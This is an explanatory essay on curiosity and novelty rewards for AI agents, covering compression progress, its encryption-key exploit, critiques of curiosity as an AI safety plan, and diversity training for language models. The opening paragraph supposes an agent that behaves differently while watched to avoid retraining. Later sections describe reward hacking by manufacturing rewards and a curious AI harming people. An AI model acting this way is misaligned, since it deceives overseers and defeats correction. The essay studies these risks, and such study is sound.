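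Their measure also doesn't distinguish an agent that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. An agent that loved novelty might choose familiar things while it believed its designers were watching, so that they wouldn't retrain it. A tester would then mistake it for an agent that pursued reward. Designers would have to repeat the test in situations where the agent believed nobody was scoring it and its choice couldn't affect its later training.

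The results may also differ between settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, since a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. A taste for novelty could also be limited to certain situations. A robot that pulled the lever to see a new room might have no interest in trying a new route, and a language model that liked unusual proofs might be content to tell the same story every time. Designers who wanted a general taste for variety would therefore need to repeat the tests with rooms, routes, proofs and stories that were not part of the original training.

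## Whether a novelty drive could stand in for human love of variety

An agent could pass all these tests and want novelty for its own sake in rooms, proofs and stories, but still want a kind of novelty that people find worthless. Of the proposed rewards, Schmidhuber's later version of the learning-progress reward has the best claim to match human taste. It rewards the agent for finding a pattern it did not know before.

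### Rewarding the discovery of patterns

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, has the agent store everything it observes and keep looking for a shorter way to write it all down. Any regularity allows a shorter description. Someone who doesn't know the law of gravity has to record a falling apple's position at every moment, while someone who does can record where and when it started to fall and calculate the rest. The reward is the number of bits the agent saves by learning:

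reward = length of the history under the old description − length of the same history under the new one

The following numbers are only an illustration, for 1,000 bits of input.

| Input | Length before learning | Length after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screen that is always dark | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A pattern the agent has not noticed before | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
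| The same pattern, once known | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while the observer is still finding shorter ways to describe it, so a face can remain beautiful after it has become boring.

Schmidhuber argues that this one reward accounts for much of art, science and humour. A listener choosing the next song should avoid both the one she has just heard ten times, which she can predict, and one whose rhythm and harmony are so strange that she can find no order in them. She should pick one with a pattern she is about to grasp. On this account, Schönberg's twelve-tone music has fewer admirers than pop because most listeners can't find its structure, and those who have studied its rules tend to like it more. A joke joins familiar ideas in a way that makes the combination shorter to describe than its parts. Scientists,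 like artists, look for regularities, but they can write down the ones they find. Schmidhuber also recalls learning to juggle after 25 and seeing himself grin in the mirror each time he improved.

Schmidhuber's account explains why both monotony and noise are boring without assuming an ideal level of surprise, and it makes taste depend on what each person already knows. The paper's evidence is mostly anecdotal, as Schmidhuber acknowledges when he proposes experiments to test whether pleasure peaks when predictions improve fastest. Later experiments support the idea only in part. Most players in Ten and colleagues' study also responded to success, and participants in Modirshanechi and colleagues' study kept returning to random images. Schmidhuber also leaves some pleasures out of his account, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song someone loves because it was playing during a first kiss.

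A novelty drive also doesn't capture how people return to old favourites. A listener may enjoy a song again after a year without it. Schmidhuber's agent stores its whole history and nothing makes it discard a good description, so the song would be exactly as boring to it as it was a year ago.

In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber treats the drive as a means to other goals. He recommends building it in because an agent with limited computing power and rare external rewards would take too long to discover by itself that curiosity is useful. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he proposed compression gain as the best and most moral goal to give an AI, and gave science and art as examples of what it would lead to.

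### A machine that manufactures discoveries

Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, replied that an AI with this goal would instead build devices that choose a secret key at random, use it to encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, and then show the AI the key.

Suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks like static, and the agent has to store all million bits. When the key appears, the agent can store just the key and a short note that the bits are zeros encrypted with it. This saves almost a million bits, so the agent earns a reward of almost a million. The device then chooses a new key and starts again.

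By comparison, discovering a new physical law that halved the length of a billion-bit archive of measurements would earn the agent a one-time reward of 500 million. A device that produced a million bits per second would yield the same reward in a little over eight minutes, and the agent could build more devices or let each stream run longer before revealing the key.

The fixes for the noisy-TV problem don't remove the temptation to watch a device that shows encrypted streams and reveals their keys. Unlike static, each stream contains a regularity that the agent didn't know and then learns. Measuring progress on fresh observations would help if each key arrived at the end of its stream, because an old key doesn't help the agent predict the next stream. This fix would fail if the device revealed each key halfway through and the agent had to train on the key before using it, because the agent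 would then predict the second half correctly.

An ideal information bonus is harder to exploit than a compression reward. Once the agent knows how the device works, a new random key gives it no information about the world's rules. Even if the designer counted each key as a fact worth knowing, the agent would gain at most 256 bits per round. The compression reward is a million bits per round because it measures how much shorter the agent's records become once it has the key.

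An agent that could only find compression gains, not create them, might well spend its life on music and physics. The objection concerns an agent that can build whatever earns the most reward. People make scientific discoveries and write songs partly because they get no comparable pleasure from reading out encryption keys. Schmidhuber's formula does not reward his examples more than any other source of equal compression gains.

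### When the trick works, and what Looks would change

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) works through a similar objection, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A *pseudorandom number generator* is a program that turns a short random number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose a seed of n bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, and the agent sees the sequence before it looks up the seed. Whether the seed earns a reward depends on how the agent measures the length of a description and which descriptions it can find. The possibilities for n = 40, leaving out the fixed length of the generator program, are as follows.

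| Agent | Length without the seed | Length with the seed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only program length and can try every seed | about 40 bits | about 40 bits | about 0 |
| Also adds a small charge for running time | about 45 bits | about 40 bits | about 5 |
| Cannot try every seed | about 1.1 trillion bits | about 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion |

An agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from the seed, because a short program could test every seed against the start of the sequence until one matched. The objection therefore does not apply to an ideal compressor. But it does apply to agents with limited computing power, which include all real agents and are the kind Schmidhuber designed his principle for.

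Looks concludes that people care what a pattern is about. He suggests giving compression progress a weight of zero for pseudorandom sequences and a positive weight for things such as books and human faces, though he admits that the weighted rule is less elegant. He thinks even music and mathematics interest people because they are rooted in bodily experience.

Weighting the data by how worthwhile it is also leaves most of the problem to whoever sets the weights. A device could encrypt photographs of faces instead of zeros, and the agent would earn its reward from data that the designer had marked as worthwhile. To prevent this, the designer would have to weight learning something about a face differently from merely unlocking a picture of one. Weights that captured all such distinctions correctly would contain most of the human taste that the formula was supposed to explain.

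His other caveat concerns timing. Most reinforcement-learning agents discount exponentially, by the same factor γ at every step. People's choices fit a *hyperbolic* curve better, in which a reward r that arrives after t steps is worth roughly r/(1 + t). Suppose someone can have a pleasure of 6 on one day or 10 the day after. Five days before the first day, the hyperbolic values are 6/6 = 1 and 10/7 = 1.43, so she plans to wait. When the first day comes, the values are 6 and 10/2 = 5, so she takes the smaller pleasure. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 would prefer the smaller pleasure at both times and would never break a plan.

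A reader with this weakness may turn to the last page of a detective story although she would have enjoyed the slow route more. Looks therefore expects people to prefer experiences that limit how fast they can be used up, even when a perfectly rational agent could get more out of something else. A film would have this advantage over a painting because it plays at a fixed pace, while viewers have to choose the order in which they explore a painting. He offers no experiment, but the idea helps to explain why people might want novelty in instalments. A designer could give an agent the taste for instalments without the impatience that makes them useful.

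Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, return to the principle for a different purpose, to help self-improving AI systems choose what to study. A system can measure compression progress only after it has done the learning, so they redefine the interesting as what is *likely* to yield progress with more effort. They prove that the best predictor is how recently the last breakthrough came. Under two standard assumptions about where data come from, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each further unit of search without one. After ten units it is about one in a thousand, leaving aside a correction that depends on the length of the data.

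How much further progress to expect also depends on how the data are assumed to be generated. When 100 bits of complexity remain to explore, the expected further progress is about 2,500 times as great for data produced by randomly typed programs as for data typed at random. An assumption that penalises long running times implies almost no further progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber then ran every short program in three simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion in one minimal programming language. Recent progress was again a sign of further progress, but the penalty for running time mattered less in these runs.

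The paper does not answer the encryption objection, and favouring whatever produced progress most recently would make the problem worse, because a device that revealed a key every second would always have produced a breakthrough within the last second. Herrmann and Schmidhuber do reply to the complaint that they ignore content. They say that a system that recognises a mathematical proof or a noisy recording can adjust how much progress it expects. This resembles Looks's weighting, except that Looks's weights express which progress is worth having. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's adjustment only improves the forecast of how much progress there will be, so an agent that recognised an encryption device would correctly expect a lot of it.

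### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a safeguard for humanity. When he launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). An AI whose main goal was to understand the universe would then have a reason to preserve humanity, and nobody would need to decide whose morality to program into it.

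He repeated the idea in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, though he called this probable, not certain. In an interview broadcast on October 20, 2026, he again said that a curious AI might prefer to see people continue to develop and spread to other planets, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). In the same interview he compared future humans to chimpanzees in a forest, whom people mostly leave alone.

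The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the original plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to compare it with the other half. Even if it began by studying people who were doing well, it would eventually learn all it could and move on, as scientists who built colonies of contented rats later returned to other experiments. It might also find that simulated people take fewer resources to study than real ones, or decide that invented creatures would be more interesting than either.

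Alexander also doubts that anyone could install the right kind of curiosity. An AI rewarded for curious behaviour might uncover lost cities and send probes to Neptune because its goal was to know the position of every atom in the solar system. With enough power, it might empty the solar system, because empty space is the easiest thing to know completely. He expects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied better by some boring object than by anything humans value. Static is such an object for prediction error, as is Yudkowsky's device for compression progress.

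Soares and Yudkowsky make both complaints more briefly in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on their book's website. They argue that developers can't engineer exact desires into an AI, and that an AI that did value truth above all would have better uses for its resources than happy, free people. As evidence of the lack of control, they note that xAI's model Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after its developers instructed it not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims. This was a written instruction, so the episode is weak evidence about what training could achieve, but it does show that telling a model to seek truth is not enough to make it do so.

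Musk gave his best defence when Patel asked why an AI would not find its own robots more interesting than people. He answered that eliminating humanity would free only enough resources for a minuscule increase in the number of identical robots, and that the AI would lose all the information people's future would have provided. If humanity used a billionth of the AI's resources, removing it would make room for a billionth more robots, which would teach the AI almost nothing because they would be copies of a familiar machine.

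This is a reasonable argument against exterminating people to make more of the same, but it is much weaker against the alternatives that Alexander and Patel describe. The AI could use the same matter for a million *different* robots, or for people it had changed to make them more informative. It could also scan everyone first and keep the information. If human history is too complicated to predict, the AI could learn how it turns out only by letting it happen, which would give it a lasting reason to watch. But wars and famines are informative too. At most, the argument gives us reason to expect that some people would survive for as long as they remained instructive, but little idea of how they would live.

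Musk most recently moved away from the AI's curiosity, suggesting that an AI's goal could be to maximise humanity's total freedom of action. He said this in an interview with *Tablet* magazine published on December 1, 2026, which the Chinese site 虎嗅网 summarised in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). This goal is closer to empowerment than to novelty, and the choices would be people's own. It would still need a rule for which choices count as different, since a thousand brands of identical toothpaste give people hardly any freedom.

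### The four bonuses against the seven requirements

The table below compares the main families of bonus with the seven requirements for matching human love of variety. It describes each bonus in its standard form, with lifetime counts and a model that doesn't forget.

| Requirement | Count-based | Surprise | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats lose value | Yes: the bonus falls with each visit | Partly: only predictable repeats do | Yes: a mastered task offers no more progress | Yes: known facts leave beliefs unchanged |
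| Value returns after a gap | No: counts never fall | No: correct forecasts stay correct | No: the agent would have to forget first | Partly: only if the world may have changed |
| Sameness at the right grain | No: it depends on the designer's labels | No: any unpredicted detail counts | Partly: it ignores differences that teach nothing, but rewards trivial lessons | No: random digits can outscore a story |
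| The new is learnable | No: every burst of static can be a new state | No: static is rewarded forever | Yes, if measured on fresh data | Yes: static tells the agent nothing about how the world works |
| A steady amount suffices | No: more new states are always better | No: more error is always better | No: faster progress is always better | No: the agent wants all of it, and then it runs out |
| Some things are exempt | No: a daily coffee loses value like any repeat | No: a familiar family meal earns nothing | No: a piece already played perfectly earns nothing | No: a well-known ritual earns nothing |
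| Variety in people's lives | No: it counts the agent's visits | No: it scores the agent's forecasts | No: it scores the agent's model | No: it scores the agent's beliefs |

Learning progress and information gain do best, mainly because they don't reward static. None of the four rewards fully meets more than two requirements, which is unsurprising because designers meant them to become unnecessary.

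Designers could fix several of these failures. The foraging agent's reward for places it had not visited recently already recovers after a gap. A daily cap on the bonus would make a steady amount of novelty sufficient, because the agent would gain nothing from more once it reached the cap. Someone could write a list of exemptions, but people differ in which routines they treasure and which they find tedious. The right grain is harder to set, for the reasons that apply to Looks's weights. Fixing the failure in the last row would take a different kind of change, because all four bonuses evaluate the agent's own experience.

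### Whose variety the bonus rewards

In one hypothetical town of a thousand people, everyone lives through the same thousand different days in the same order. In another town of the same size, each person repeats a single day a thousand times, but no two people have the same day. An agent visits one person each day, never the same person twice, and receives a count-based bonus with β = 1 for each kind of day it sees. In both towns it sees a thousand kinds of day once each and earns 1,000, so it has no reason to prefer either town.

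Under the same formula, each resident of the first town earns 1,000, while each resident of the second earns 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√1,000, or about 62. Everyone in the second town is like the player who repeats the same level forever, yet the town looks very diverse to a visitor. Economic models with a single representative consumer also leave out this difference between the variety in a town and the variety in each resident's life. None of the improvements to the measure of novelty would help, because even an agent with a perfect copy of human boredom would be just as satisfied with the second town, where its own days would all be different.

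Conversely, an agent's work can be monotonous while the people it serves lead varied lives. An agent that managed a city's water supply might look at the same few gauges for decades, and forcing it to vary its work would do the city's residents no good. Pressman's hope that AI successors would get bored in a way people value therefore bears on whether the successors' own lives would be worth having, which is separate from whether humans would get the variety they want.

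A designer could instead reward the agent for variety in each person's life. The agent would then need to estimate what people experience, and it would have a motive to interfere with people who prefer routine, such as a man who has drunk the same coffee for forty years. To leave him alone, it would have to give each person only as much variety as that person wants. But an agent that already aims to give people what they want needs no separate term for variety. It would provide variety to those who like it for the same reason it would provide warmth to those who are cold, and it could itself be indifferent to novelty. A separate term would still be useful as a correction if the agent's model of what people want systematically undervalued variety, for instance because it learned from single choices rather than from a whole year of them.

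### Learning what people find interesting

If no short formula captures the right grain, a designer can try to learn it from people. An agent that chooses its tasks by learning progress can always find another trivial variant to master, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of two. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, including what people have written about things that interest or bore them. Given a list of tasks the agent already does well, the model picks out which of the others would be worthwhile and new. The agent then practises those on which it is also making learning progress. It learned better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses a language model to write code for new environments, so the agent isn't limited to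 a fixed list of tasks.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the method works in practice but object that what a human would want to learn next need not be what helps a machine to learn. They add that a language model has no special insight into which data it could itself compress further, and they doubt that the model could pick out promising directions in fields that people have not yet explored.

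For a designer who wants to match human taste, this objection is a reason in favour, because the designer wants to know what a human would find interesting. A language model can classify three pieces of wood as similar to two, and an encryption key as dull, without anyone listing such cases in advance. Its output might also reflect the fact that people don't tire of family dinners.

The learned measure has other weaknesses. People write about what strikes them, so text is a poor record of the routines they are happy to repeat. Their writing also reflects what holds their attention, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. And once an agent maximises the language model's rating, that rating is a reward like any other. A strong enough agent might look for tasks that only sound fascinating in their descriptions, as it would look for keys under Schmidhuber's formula. OMNI's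 experiments don't test this, because its agents practise the tasks and can't rewrite the descriptions. The learned measure could therefore improve the third row of the table, and perhaps the sixth, but it improves the seventh only if the designer applies it to people's days instead of the agent's tasks.

### Rewarding varied answers for users

Developers of language models can add variety to people's lives more modestly, by giving users more varied text. In standard training from human feedback, a model writes answers, a *reward model* trained on people's preferences scores them, and the training reinforces the ones that score highly. This tends to make the model's output less varied, so a thousand requests for a story may produce a thousand similar stories.

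*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states as it writes. In tests on summarising text and following instructions, this increased diversity on several measures, while agreement with human preferences stayed about as high as with ordinary training. But the bonus measures what is new to the model, so users benefit only to the extent that the same things seem new to them.

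Other methods compare whole answers to the same request. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) samples a pool of answers, divides them by quality, and trains the model to prefer the most unusual good answer to the most ordinary bad one. The trained model invented characters whose attributes were 45.6% more diverse, and its stories were 74.6% more diverse. It won quality comparisons about as often as models with standard training. An incoherent answer gains nothing from being unusual, because the method only favors unusual answers from the good group.

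In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), Chung and colleagues give more weight during training to good pieces of writing that differ from others on the same prompt. Their best eight-billion-parameter model was about as diverse as a collection of human writing and about as good as the then-leading models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li and colleagues combine a quality score with a learned judgement of whether two answers differ in meaning and not only in wording. They report that models trained this way gave better and more varied answers than models trained on quality alone. Hu and colleagues' bonus for new correct answers also improved both quality and variety at moderate weights.

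These methods come closer to the last requirement than any exploration bonus, because people read the result. They also judge sameness at a better level of detail than counting words would, at least where they compare meanings. But they measure how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from one another, and a person who asks once sees only one of them. If a thousand users each receive a different story, the collection is diverse even if every user gets the same kind of story every night, as in the second town. A more varied pool does help someone who asks for a story every evening, though chance will sometimes give her two similar ones in a row.

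To do better, the system would have to remember what each reader has already read, bring back old favourites after a while, and keep offering the same bedtime story to a child who wants it every night. The published gains don't show whether readers would be less bored after a year, because the experiments score collections of answers and don't follow anyone for that long. A trial could give some readers the varied model and others a standard model of equal quality for several months, and record who keeps reading and who asks for something different.
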